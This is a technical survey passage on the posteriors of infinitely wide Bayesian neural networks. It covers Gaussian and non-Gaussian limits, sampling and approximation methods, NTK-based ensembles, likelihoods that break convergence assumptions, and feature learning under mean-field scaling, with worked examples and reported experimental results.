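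Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, applied these formulas to eight regression datasets, each with 308 to 11,934 points. They chose the depth, nonlinearity and prior variances using held-out data. The infinite-width network had the lowest error on three datasets and tied for the lowest on two more, when compared with ensembles of networks, two approximate Bayesian methods and a Gaussian process with the common squared-exponential kernel. So the limit is a competitive method on small datasets, as well as an approximation to finite networks.

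### Classification

A softmax likelihood multiplied by a Gaussian prior does not give a Gaussian posterior, and its normalising constant has no closed form. But the likelihood depends only on $F$, the list of outputs at the training inputs, so one can split the posterior at a test input into two parts:

$$p(f_* \mid D) = \int p(f_* \mid F)\, p(F \mid D)\, dF.$$

The first factor, $p(f_* \mid F)$, is Gaussian. Its mean and variance come from the regression formulas, with $F$ in place of $Y$ and no noise. Only $p(F \mid D)$ requires sampling. For each sample of $F$, one draws $f_*$ from the Gaussian and applies the softmax. The average of the results is the predicted class distribution.

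Adlam and colleagues used a Markov chain method called elliptical slice sampling, which they ran on the training and test outputs together. Applied to $F$, one step works as follows:

1. Draw a new vector $F'$ from the Gaussian prior.
2. Draw a threshold uniformly between zero and the likelihood of the current $F$.
3. Choose a random angle $\omega$ and propose $F\cos\omega + F'\sin\omega$.
4. Accept the proposal if its likelihood exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, narrow the range of angles towards zero, which is the current $F$, and choose again.

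If $F$ and $F'$ are independent draws from the prior, then their combination at any fixed angle is also a draw from the prior. The proposals therefore preserve the prior, and whether they are accepted depends only on the likelihood. The method has no step size to tune. But with 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and ten classes, $F$ contains 450,000 numbers, and the chain may converge slowly.

Adlam and colleagues compared the resulting classifiers with finite networks trained by gradient descent. They tuned the kernel over 250 trials on 5,000 held-out images, then gave the finite networks the same depth, nonlinearity and initial variances. They tuned the networks' width (up to 512), learning rate and training time separately. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, so zero is ideal.

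| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, finite | 48.7% | 0.209 |
| Fully connected, infinite width | 51.8% | 0.072 |
| Convolutional, finite | 57.6% | 0.283 |
| Convolutional, infinite width | 60.9% | 0.031 |

Adlam and colleagues also tuned every setting of the finite networks separately. The fully connected network still reached only 47.8% accuracy. The convolutional network's accuracy rose to 63.2%, higher than at infinite width, but its calibration error stayed high at 0.265. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the finite convolutional network in the table had an average confidence of 72%, against 46% at infinite width.

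Adlam and colleagues concluded that the finite networks' overconfidence comes partly from the training method rather than the prior. This is plausible, but their comparison changes both the network's width and whether predictions are averaged over a posterior or come from a single trained network. They did not include a finite Bayesian network with the same prior, which would help separate the two effects.

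One can avoid sampling by treating the class labels as regression targets, for example 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The regression formulas then give an exact posterior, but for a model that allows labels to be any real number, such as 0.37 or −2. To turn this posterior into class probabilities, Adlam and colleagues computed the probability that each class's output was the largest. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, their convolutional kernel reached a median accuracy of 65.9% and a median calibration error of 0.046. Although the regression likelihood is wrong for class labels, using it doesn't obviously make predictions worse.

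### A random readout variance

The Student-t limit that Caporali and colleagues derived is not Gaussian, yet it needs no sampling. Let $\sigma^2$ be the unknown variance that the readout layer and the noise share, with inverse-gamma prior density proportional to $\sigma^{-2(a+1)} e^{-b/\sigma^2}$. Factor $\sigma^2$ out of the kernel, and let $K$ and $k_*$ now denote what remains. For a fixed $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean and variance at $x_*$ are

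$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + I)^{-1} Y, \qquad \sigma^2 v_* = \sigma^2\left[K(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+I)^{-1}k_*\right].$$

The mean does not depend on $\sigma^2$, because changing the variance scales the function and the noise together. The posterior of $\sigma^2$ is again inverse-gamma, with $a$ replaced by $a + n/2$ and $b$ replaced by $b + \frac12 Y^\top (K+I)^{-1} Y$. Averaging the Gaussians over this posterior gives a Student-t distribution with $2a + n$ degrees of freedom, centre $\mu_*$ and squared scale

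$$\frac{b + \frac12 Y^\top (K+I)^{-1} Y}{a + n/2}\; v_*.$$

All of this uses one factorisation of $K + I$, so the cost is about the same as for ordinary regression.

The term $Y^\top (K+I)^{-1} Y$ is large when the targets are unlikely under the prior. In the earlier example of the ReLU kernel with one training point and a test input at 90 degrees, suppose $a = b = 3$. If $y = 1$, the predictive mean is 0.16 and the variance is 1.23. If $y = 4$, the mean is 0.64 and the variance rises to 2.66.

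However, the proof that finite networks approach this limit requires $b$ to be more than 1.5 times the sum of the squared targets. The term $\frac12 Y^\top (K+I)^{-1} Y$ is never more than half that sum, so under this condition the targets can increase the numerator by less than a third. The example with $y = 4$ falls outside the theorem, which would require $b$ to be above 24. The formula for the limiting posterior holds without this condition, and finite networks may approach it in more cases than the proof covers.

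A Student-t distribution can also arise when the number of training points is comparable to the network's width, according to *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022).

Each hidden unit can also have its own random variance, which all its outgoing weights share. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) covers posteriors for such networks, where the weights can have heavy tails and the infinite-width limits are mixtures of Gaussians.

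### Weights with infinite variance

If the readout weights have infinite variance, the limiting process has no covariance function, so the regression formulas cannot be applied. The natural family of such priors is the $\alpha$-stable distributions. The sum of $H$ independent copies of a symmetric $\alpha$-stable variable, divided by $H^{1/\alpha}$, has the same distribution as a single copy. The Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, the Cauchy distribution has $\alpha = 1$, and the variance is infinite for every $\alpha$ below 2. Scaling the readout weights by $H^{-1/\alpha}$ makes the network converge to a stable process, and the convergence theorem also covers its posterior.

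Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a way to sample this posterior for networks with one hidden layer. Their hidden units output the sign of a random linear function, so each unit splits the input space with a hyperplane and outputs $+1$ on one side and $-1$ on the other. On a finite set of inputs, only a finite number of sign patterns can occur. Call them $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_L$, and let $q_\ell$ be the probability of pattern $\tau_\ell$ under the prior. The outputs then have a hidden Gaussian structure. Given independent positive random scales $s_1, \dots, s_L$, they are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix

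$$\nu \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell\, q_\ell^{2/\alpha}\, \tau_\ell \tau_\ell^\top,$$

where $\nu$ sets the overall size. When $\alpha = 2$, every $s_\ell$ equals 1, and the sum is the ordinary kernel matrix. When $\alpha$ is below 2, the scales have heavy tails, so a few can be much larger than the rest. The function then has large jumps across the corresponding hyperplanes.

The sampler alternates between updating the scales given the data and drawing predictions from the Gaussian they define. The posterior over the scales depends on the targets, so the effective kernel does too, unlike the kernel in the ordinary Gaussian limit.

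The number of possible sign patterns grows roughly like $n^{d^0}$ for $n$ inputs with $d^0$ coordinates. A hundred points in general position have 200 possible patterns on a line, 9,902 in a plane, and about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ in ten dimensions. The method is therefore practical only for inputs with two or three coordinates, such as locations on a map.

In tests on step functions with one and two inputs, Loría and Bhadra's stable process predicted more accurately than two Gaussian process methods and a finite Bayesian network of 100 units, all of which smoothed out the jumps. The results were less clear for real house prices in Taipei, predicted from location, where the mean absolute error was 0.415 for the stable process and 0.402 for a Bayesian Gaussian process, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05. Infinite-variance weights seem to help when the function has jumps, but they showed no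 advantage on the house prices.

### Larger datasets

For large datasets, even the Gaussian case needs an approximation. de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, used the Nyström method, which selects $r$ training points as anchors and reconstructs the whole kernel matrix from the columns that belong to them:

$$K \approx K_{:S}\, K_{SS}^{-1}\, K_{S:}.$$

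Here $S$ is the set of anchors, $K_{:S}$ contains their $r$ columns, $K_{S:}$ is its transpose, and $K_{SS}$ contains the kernel values among the anchors. The number of operations falls from order $n^3$ to order $nr^2$. With 50,000 training points and 500 anchors, that is about 10,000 times fewer.

The approximation usually applies to $K$ alone, with the noise term $\sigma^2 I$ added afterwards. De Araújo and Gonçalves instead approximate the whole matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$. As written, their approximation has rank $r$, so it has no inverse when $r$ is smaller than $n$. The regression formulas then make sense only within the smaller space that the anchors span.

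Their kernel mixes the limits of a tanh-like network and a leaky ReLU network (leaky ReLU units keep a small slope for negative inputs). Each run on real data with 500 anchors took about two seconds, including fitting the prior variances, but the accuracy was uneven. On a dataset of superconducting materials, the root-mean-square error was 18.5 kelvin, compared with a standard deviation of 34.2 in the training targets. On samples of 10,000 to 50,000 songs, the error in predicting the year of release was between 11.3 and 11.6 years, slightly more than the targets' standard deviation of about 11, so always predicting the average year would have done about as well.

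de Araújo and Gonçalves attribute part of this error to the fixed number of anchors. The fitting may also have contributed. Apart from the noise variance, the fitted settings came out almost identical for songs and superconductors. The authors read the similar values across the song samples as stability, but they could also mean that 50 passes over the data barely moved the settings from their starting values. So the experiment shows that the method is fast, but not that it approximates the exact posterior well on large datasets.

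Another option is to start from better features and use fewer training points. Adlam and colleagues took features from an image network already trained on ImageNet and put an infinitely wide network on top of them. Median accuracy on corrupted test images was 75.8% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 81.3% with the full training set. The second figure equals that of an ensemble of finite-width networks that also used dropout and recalibrated its confidences. As Adlam and colleagues acknowledge, the method is not fully Bayesian, because the posterior ignores any uncertainty about the pretrained features.

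### Networks trained by gradient descent

People usually train wide networks by gradient descent. They may train several from different random starting weights, forming a deep ensemble, and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. At infinite width, the members of the ensemble also follow a Gaussian process with a closed form, but this process is not generally a posterior.

To see why, consider one way to sample from the Gaussian posterior when there is no noise. Draw a function $f_0$ from the prior, then correct it so that it fits the targets:

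$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The mean and variance of $f(x)$ agree with the regression formulas at $\sigma^2 = 0$. Gradient descent also starts from a random function $f_0$, given by the initial weights. If the network is infinitely wide, uses the NTK parametrisation and trains on squared error with very small steps until it converges, it ends at

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big),$$

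where $\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$ is the neural tangent kernel. It describes how much a gradient step on the error at $x'$ changes the output at $x$. For a finite network, $\Theta$ is random and changes during training, but in the infinite-width limit it is fixed. The correction therefore has the same form as in Bayesian inference but uses a different kernel.

In the ReLU example, the neural tangent kernel is

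$$\Theta(t) = K(t) + \frac{(\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi},$$

where the extra term comes from training the first layer. It equals 2 at zero degrees and $1/\pi$ at 90 degrees. With one noiseless training point $y = 1$ and a test input at 90 degrees, the posterior has mean 0.318 and variance 0.899. The ensemble has mean 0.159 and variance 0.924. In this noiseless setting, the ensemble's variance is never smaller than the posterior's, because the Bayesian correction is the linear correction that leaves the least variance.

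The two agree if one trains only the readout layer and leaves the other layers at their random initial values. The part of $\Theta$ that comes from the readout weights equals $K$, so each trained network is an exact sample from the noiseless posterior.

If every layer is trained, one can instead change the starting function. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the ensemble's covariance takes the form of a posterior covariance if $f_0$ has kernel $\Theta$ instead of $K$. Adding an independent random function with kernel $\Theta - K$ to each network gives $f_0$ this kernel. One such function is the dot product of a vector of independent standard Gaussians and the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights below the readout layer. Zanger and colleagues credit this idea to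 He and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to build Bayesian ensembles.

The modified ensemble samples a true posterior, but its prior is a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$, whereas the independent Gaussian prior on the weights gives one with kernel $K$. In the example, the mean stays at 0.159, but the variance more than doubles to 1.95 because the prior variance rises from 1 to 2. The ensemble is now Bayesian, but its variance is further from that of the original Bayesian network than it was before the change.

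Zanger and colleagues also showed how to measure this uncertainty without training many networks. In random network distillation, one network learns to match a second, fixed random network on the training inputs, and its error on other inputs indicates how unfamiliar they are. At infinite width, half of the expected squared error equals the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble. Adding their random function makes the error follow the posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$, but centred at zero. Since the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent, one network with many outputs gives many posterior samples. In a small test with 10 training points, 5,000 test points and 512 outputs, the gap between these errors and the variance across separately trained networks shrank as the width increased.

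## Likelihoods that break the assumption

The convergence theorem requires the likelihood to depend only on the network's outputs, to be continuous and bounded, to have a positive average under the limiting prior, and to stay the same as the width grows. Hron and colleagues gave no examples of likelihoods that break these conditions. The examples below, through the collapse under mean-field scaling, are elementary calculations rather than published results. In several of them the posterior still converges to the expected limit, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The condition that the likelihood stays fixed matters most because it determines whether the hidden layers learn anything from the targets.

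### Likelihoods that depend on hidden units

Suppose we want sparse hidden activity, and multiply the likelihood by a penalty on the hidden units at a training input $x$:

$$\exp\Big\{-\sum_{j=1}^H h_j(x)^2\Big\}.$$

The product no longer depends on the outputs alone. Take the earlier network with one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and inputs of length 1, whose output has prior variance 1 at every input. The penalty is a product over the units, so it reweights the distribution of each unit's incoming weights separately, and by the same factor at every width. The units stay independent and the central limit theorem still gives a Gaussian process, but with a different kernel. Before conditioning on any targets, the penalty lowers the variance at $x$ from 1 to 0.24. It raises the variance at $-x$ to 1.27, because units that are inactive at $x$ are not penalized and so become more common.

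If the penalty uses the average of $h_j(x)^2$ instead of the sum, the posterior converges to the usual limit, even though the likelihood still depends on the hidden units. The average converges to $1/2$ as the width grows, so the penalty multiplies the likelihood of every function by nearly the same number, which cancels when we normalise.

A noise level that the network predicts is a different case. Let the network have a second output $g(x)$, and let the noise at $x$ have variance $e^{g(x)}$. The likelihood of one target is

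$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi e^{g(x)}}}\exp\left\{-\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2e^{g(x)}}\right\}.$$

A Gaussian likelihood with mean $f(x)$ and variance $e^{g(x)}$ depends only on the network's two outputs, as the theorem requires, but it isn't bounded. If $f(x) = y$, it grows without limit as $g(x)$ goes to $-\infty$. Changing the variance to $s_{\min} + e^{g(x)}$, with $s_{\min} > 0$, makes the likelihood bounded. Without this floor, the theorem does not apply as stated, although the posterior may still converge. The two outputs are independent under the limiting prior but not under the posterior, because a target far from $f(x)$ is also evidence of large noise. The limiting posterior is not Gaussian and generally needs sampling.

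### Likelihoods with jumps

For labels $+1$ and $-1$, the zero-one likelihood equals 1 if every training output has the same sign as its label and 0 otherwise. It jumps where an output is zero. Under weak convergence, the average of a bounded function with jumps still converges if the limiting distribution assigns probability zero to the points where the function jumps. A Gaussian output with positive variance equals zero with probability zero, so the proof still holds.

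The average likelihood is positive here too. If the outputs at two training inputs have correlation $\rho$ under the limiting prior, the probability that both are positive is

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

For perpendicular inputs in the ReLU example, $\rho = 1/\pi$, so the average likelihood is about 0.30 if both labels are positive and about 0.20 if they differ.

Jumps in the likelihood cause problems if the limiting prior puts positive probability on the functions where they occur. Suppose the $n$-th prior puts all its probability on the constant function $1/n$, and we observe the label $+1$. The likelihood is 1 for every $n$, but the priors converge to a point mass on the zero function, whose likelihood is 0. Bayes' rule therefore gives no posterior for the limiting prior.

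### Noise that vanishes

Without noise, the likelihood is 1 if the function passes exactly through the targets and 0 otherwise. The average of this likelihood under a Gaussian prior with an invertible kernel matrix is zero. The likelihood also fails a technical condition of the theorem by Hron and colleagues, which requires the targets to have a density with respect to the same measure for all values of the outputs. It fails because a noiseless target has all its probability at $f(x)$, which changes with the function. The regression formulas at $\sigma^2 = 0$ still define a Gaussian process, but the theorem does not connect it to finite networks.

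A noise variance that shrinks with the width also breaks the assumption, even if it shrinks slowly. Return to the prior that gives probability $1 - 1/n$ to the constant function 0 and $1/n$ to the constant function 1. Let the target be 1, and let the noise variance be $1/(4\log n)$, which is still 0.018 when $n$ is a million. The posterior odds of the function 1 against the function 0 are then

$$\frac{1/n}{(1-1/n)\,e^{-2\log n}} = \frac{n^2}{n-1} \approx n.$$

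The posterior therefore converges to the function 1, which the limiting prior rules out. With fixed noise it converges to the function 0.

Wide networks with Gaussian readout weights are less fragile than this example. Suppose there is one training point and the noise variance is $\sigma^2/H$. Given the hidden layer, the output has variance $A$, and the target has a Gaussian density with variance $A + \sigma^2/H$. This density can be large when $A$ is near zero, but it is at most of order $\sqrt H$, while the probability of such a hidden layer falls exponentially in $H$. The posterior therefore still converges to the noiseless limit. The same argument works for several training points if the limiting kernel matrix is invertible.

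### Why a fixed likelihood leaves the hidden layers unchanged

The kernel of the ordinary Gaussian limit does not depend on the targets, so there is no feature learning (adaptation of the hidden layers to the targets). In *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2021) attribute this to a mismatch in size between the prior and the likelihood.

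They work mainly with deep Gaussian processes, in which each unit of a layer is an independent draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the layer below. For layer $l$, let the Gram matrix $G_l$ contain the average, over the layer's units, of the product of a unit's values at each pair of inputs. The next layer depends on layer $l$ only through this matrix. If all layers have width $H$, the posterior density of the Gram matrices satisfies

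$$\frac1H \log p(G_1,\dots,G_L \mid D) \to -\sum_{l=1}^L \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(0,G_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,K(G_{l-1}))\big) + \text{const},$$

where $K(G_{l-1})$ is the kernel matrix that layer $l-1$ passes on. The log prior density grows in proportion to $H$. The log-likelihood does not grow, so it disappears after division by $H$, and the targets disappear with it. The right-hand side is largest when $G_l = K(G_{l-1})$ in every layer, which is the ordinary kernel recursion.

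For example, suppose a change in the Gram matrices has a KL divergence of 0.05 and makes the targets 1,000 times more likely. At width 100, the change lowers the prior density by a factor of about $e^5$, or 150, so the posterior favours it. At width 1,000, the factor is about $e^{50}$, which is far too large for the 1,000-fold gain in likelihood to offset.

### Mean-field scaling

Mean-field scaling divides the output by the width instead of its square root. With one hidden layer and readout weights $v_j$ of variance 1, the network computes

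$$g(x) = \frac1H\sum_{j=1}^H v_j h_j(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt H},$$

where $f$ is the output under the usual scaling. If $f(x)$ has prior variance $K(x,x)$, then $g(x)$ has variance $K(x,x)/H$, so the prior converges to the zero function.

With a fixed Gaussian likelihood, every condition of the convergence theorem holds, since the likelihood of the zero function is positive. The posterior therefore converges to the zero function too, whatever the targets are. Suppose $K(x,x) = 1$, the noise variance is 0.1 and the target is 1. Treating the output as exactly Gaussian, the predictive mean at $x$ is

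$$\frac{1/H}{1/H + 0.1},$$

which is 0.09 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 1,000.

To counter this, one can multiply the log-likelihood by $H$. In regression, this is the same as reducing the noise variance to $\sigma^2/H$, or as observing every training point $H$ times. The factors of $H$ in the formula above then cancel, and the mean returns to $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. But the Gaussian approximation is no longer reliable, as one can see by rewriting the exponent of the likelihood:

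$$\frac{H}{2\sigma^2}\big(y - g(x)\big)^2 = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\sqrt H\,y - f(x)\big)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the fixed likelihood for an ordinary network whose targets have been multiplied by $\sqrt H$. These targets lie about $\sqrt H$ prior standard deviations from zero. The central limit theorem describes outputs within a few standard deviations, and the network's prior is not close to Gaussian that far out.

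Both the scale of the output and the strength of the likelihood matter:

| Output divided by | Log-likelihood | Limit of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt H$ | fixed | Gaussian process prior conditioned on noisy targets |
| $\sqrt H$ | multiplied by $H$ | the same prior conditioned on noiseless targets |
| $H$ | fixed | the zero function |
| $H$ | multiplied by $H$ | a function and a kernel that both depend on the targets |

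In a network with a fixed number of outputs, the hidden layers learn only under the last combination. If the output has the usual scale, a hidden layer that is typical under the prior can fit the targets with readout weights of ordinary size. Even a very strong likelihood therefore does not favour an atypical hidden layer enough to outweigh its tiny prior probability.

### Choosing a function and a kernel together

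Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, describe the posterior in the last row of the table. They use large deviations theory, which measures how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. For the mean-field output $g$ at a finite set of inputs, the prior probability of being near a vector $h$ behaves like

$$P(g \approx h) \approx e^{-H\,I(h)}.$$

The function $I$ is called the rate function. It is zero for typical outputs and larger for rarer ones.

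If the kernel matrix were fixed at some $\kappa$, then $g$ would be Gaussian and its rate function would be $\frac12 h^\top\kappa^{-1}h$. In a finite network, however, the kernel is an average over $H$ random hidden units, and it fluctuates. The probability that it is near $\kappa$ behaves like $e^{-H J(\kappa)}$, where $J$ is zero at the NNGP kernel $\kappa_0$ and positive elsewhere. The network can produce an unusual output through unusual readout weights, an unusual kernel or both. At large width, the most probable combination dominates, so

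$$I(h) = \min_\kappa\left\{\tfrac12 h^\top\kappa^{-1}h + J(\kappa)\right\}.$$

These facts about the prior come from earlier work. Papagiannouli and colleagues added the data through the likelihood $\exp\{-H\mathcal L(g)\}$, with the loss $\mathcal L(g) = \frac12\sum_i (g(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Since the log-likelihood now grows at the same rate as the log prior probability, the posterior rate function is simply the sum of the loss and the prior rate:

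$$I_{\text{post}}(h) = \min_\kappa\left\{\tfrac12\sum_i (h(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \tfrac12 h^\top\kappa^{-1}h + J(\kappa)\right\} + \text{const}.$$

The posterior concentrates where this function is smallest. For a fixed $\kappa$, the best $h$ is the usual posterior mean of Gaussian process regression with noise variance 1. Substituting it leaves a problem for the kernel alone:

$$\min_\kappa\left\{J(\kappa) + \tfrac12\, Y^\top(\kappa_{XX}+I)^{-1}Y\right\},$$

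where $\kappa_{XX}$ is the part of $\kappa$ that belongs to the training inputs and $I$ inside the bracket is the identity matrix. The term $J(\kappa)$ is lowest at the NNGP kernel, while a larger kernel makes the other term smaller, because it lets the function reach the targets more cheaply.

Papagiannouli and colleagues also solved the prior rate for linear hidden units and a single input, which gives a simple worked example. With one hidden layer and an NNGP kernel value of 1, the rate is $J(\kappa) = \frac12(\kappa - \log\kappa - 1)$. For a target $y$, setting the derivative of the kernel problem to zero gives

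$$(\kappa-1)(\kappa+1)^2 = \kappa y^2.$$

If $y = 0$, the solution is $\kappa = 1$, the NNGP kernel. For any other target the right-hand side is positive, so $\kappa$ must be greater than 1. Solving the equation for a few targets gives:

| Target | Prediction with the NNGP kernel | Selected kernel value | Prediction with the selected kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
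| 2 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.64 | 4.11 |

With a fixed kernel, the prediction is always half the target, but with a selected kernel the fraction rises from 55% to 82% as the target grows from 1 to 5. The posterior prediction is therefore no longer linear in the targets. Because the hidden units in this example are linear, the nonlinearity comes entirely from the change in the kernel.

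Papagiannouli and colleagues conclude that the selected kernel differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the targets are not all zero. They point out in their proof that the data term changes as the kernel moves away from $\kappa_0$. This is not quite enough, because $J$ could rise faster than the data term falls. The proof also requires $J$ to be flat at $\kappa_0$, so that a small move barely raises $J$ but lowers the data term in proportion to the size of the move. $J$ is flat there in the linear example. For the target 1, moving the kernel from 1 to 1.25 raises $J$ by 0.013 and lowers the data term by 0.027.

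The conclusion can fail when units output only $+1$ or $-1$. The squared outputs are always 1, so the kernel value at a single training input cannot change, and the selected kernel is the NNGP kernel for every target. Papagiannouli and colleagues exclude such units by assuming a Lipschitz nonlinearity.

The same fluctuations give the prior heavier tails than its Gaussian limit. For linear units and a single input, the rate function grows like $|h|$ with one hidden layer and $|h|^{2/(L+1)}$ with $L$ hidden layers, whereas for a fixed kernel it grows like $h^2$. In the linear example, the rate at $h = 1$ is 0.377, compared with 0.5 for the fixed kernel. At width 100, $h = 1$ corresponds to an ordinary output $f$ ten standard deviations from zero, which the network produces roughly $e^{12}$, or 200,000, times more often than the Gaussian process does.

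Papagiannouli and colleagues tested the predicted tails by drawing ten million random one-hidden-layer ReLU networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The measured decay rates approached the rate function as the width grew. They also sampled the posterior of a width-128 network trained on six points from a step function. At test input 5, the strengthened likelihood gave a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.19, while the usual scaling with a fixed likelihood gave a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.98.

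The second experiment is weaker evidence that the kernel changes. Even with a fixed kernel, dividing the output by $\sqrt{128}$ and strengthening the likelihood would reduce the standard deviation from 1.98 to 0.17, so the rescaling accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. The kernel's effect would show up mainly in the means, which differ by only 3%.

This kind of learning also removes the Bayesian network's uncertainty in the infinite-width limit when the posterior rate function has a single minimum, because the posterior over $g$ converges to a point mass on one function. At finite width the predictions still vary, but their standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt H$ if the minimum is smooth and well-behaved. In the ordinary limit, by contrast, the hidden layers learn nothing but the predictive variance stays positive.

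### More outputs instead of a stronger likelihood

Yang and colleagues keep the usual scaling of each output and let the number of outputs grow with the width. They give the network $H$ copies of the original targets, each with its own readout weights. The copies share all the hidden layers, and given the last Gram matrix they are independent, so the log-likelihood is $H$ times that of the original targets. In this "Bayesian representation learning limit", the Gram matrices maximise

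$$\log p(Y \mid G_L) - \sum_{l=1}^L \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(0,G_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,K(G_{l-1}))\big),$$

if all layers have equal width. If the maximum is unique, the posterior over the Gram matrices converges to a point mass there. Yang and colleagues proved uniqueness for linear models. In nonlinear models, they started the optimisation from very different points and found the same maximum.

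This looks like the problem of Papagiannouli and colleagues, but it can select a different kernel. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a single training point and one hidden layer with the linear kernel, the likelihood term is

$$\log p(y \mid \kappa) = -\tfrac12\log(\kappa+1) - \frac{y^2}{2(\kappa+1)} + \text{const},$$

and the KL term equals $J(\kappa)$ from the linear example. The logarithm is new. It appears because $H$ outputs with independent readout weights are also evidence about how much outputs vary. For the targets 0, 1, 2 and 5, the selected kernel values are 0.62, 0.80, 1.39 and 4.12. Even targets of zero change the kernel: if a large number of outputs are all zero, the output variance is probably small. The kernel keeps its NNGP value of 1 only if $y^2 = 2$, which is the prior variance of a noisy target.

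In deeper models the hidden layers move gradually from the inputs to the targets. For linear kernels, equal widths and no noise, Yang and colleagues derived the exact solution

$$G_l = G_0\big(G_0^{-1}G_{L+1}\big)^{l/(L+1)},$$

where $G_0$ is the Gram matrix of the inputs and $G_{L+1}$ that of the targets. With a single training point, if $G_0 = 1$, $G_{L+1} = 16$ and there are three hidden layers, their values are 2, 4 and 8.

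For deep Gaussian processes, the posterior over each hidden unit's values at the training inputs is exactly Gaussian in this limit, with mean zero and covariance $G_l$. For Bayesian neural networks, this posterior is not Gaussian and has no closed form. Yang and colleagues approximated it with a learned transformation of a Gaussian, which closely reproduced the Gram matrices of a sampled network, while a plain Gaussian approximation did not.

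Yang and colleagues also compared deep Gaussian processes of finite width with the limit, again by sampling. The Gram matrices agreed well in most cases once the width was at least 128. To test the method in practice, they optimised the objective on nine regression datasets, using 300 anchor points to reduce computation. The error was clearly lower than that of a fixed-kernel version of the same architecture on eight of the datasets. On the smallest dataset, yacht (308 points), the error fell from 0.94 to 0.58, but on the largest, protein (45,730 points), it fell only from 4.21 to 4.10. The fixed-kernel version had a few tunable prior settings, so the gain comes from the much greater freedom of the Gram matrices. Yang and colleagues warn that their method gives only a point estimate of the Gram matrices, so it lacks the protection against overfitting that a full posterior over a deep Gaussian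 process provides.

### Reduced entropy and learnability

Mean-field networks learn features even at infinite width, but infinite width does not enlarge the class of functions that the posterior can learn from a polynomial number of examples, as Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) proved in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*. In this sense, having infinitely many units does not let these networks learn functions that no reasonably small network could represent.

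Their inputs are strings of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is a function $y$ with values between $-1$ and 1. Let $\mathcal L(g)$ now be the mean squared error of the network over all $2^d$ inputs. They measure how hard the target is to represent by its reduced entropy,

$$s_\infty(y,\varepsilon) = \limsup_{H\to\infty}\; -\frac1H\log P_H\big(\mathcal L(g)\le\varepsilon\big),$$

where $P_H$ is the prior at width $H$. If the reduced entropy is 0.05, a random network of width 1,000 achieves the required error with probability of about $e^{-50}$. In the language of large deviations, the reduced entropy is essentially the smallest value of the prior rate function among all functions with error at most $\varepsilon$.

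The learner is a posterior with density proportional to $\exp\{-H\beta\,\hat{\mathcal L}(g)\}$ with respect to the prior, where $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the mean squared error on the training data and $\beta$ does not depend on the width. The likelihood therefore strengthens with the width, as it must under mean-field scaling. For a family of targets, one for each $d$, and networks of fixed depth, Vaintrob and Hänni proved that the following are equivalent:

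- The posterior at infinite width reaches a small error over all inputs, on average, from a number of random examples that is polynomial in $d$.
- The same holds for the posterior at some width that is polynomial in $d$.
- Some network with polynomial width and weights of polynomial size computes the target with a small error.
- The reduced entropy is at most polynomial in $d$.

Parity, for example, is $+1$ if the number of negative bits is even and $-1$ if it is odd. It depends only on the sum of the bits, so one hidden layer with about $d$ steep S-shaped units can compute it, and the posterior can learn it from polynomially many examples. Methods with a fixed kernel, including the ordinary infinite-width limit, provably need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities.

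Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small network implies low reduced entropy by copying it into a wide one. They divide the $H$ units of each layer into groups, one for each unit of the small network, and require every unit in a group to approximate the corresponding small-network unit. If the small network has $W$ units per layer, this constrains only about $d + W + 1$ numbers per unit: its $d$ weights from the input, its average weight from each of the $W$ groups in the layer below, and its readout weight. The other weights can vary freely under the prior because their effects nearly cancel. With $d = 20$ and $W = 10$, that is 31 numbers per unit, however wide the network is. The log-probability of satisfying these constraints is therefore proportional to $H$, with a polynomial factor, so dividing by $H$ gives a polynomial bound on the reduced entropy.

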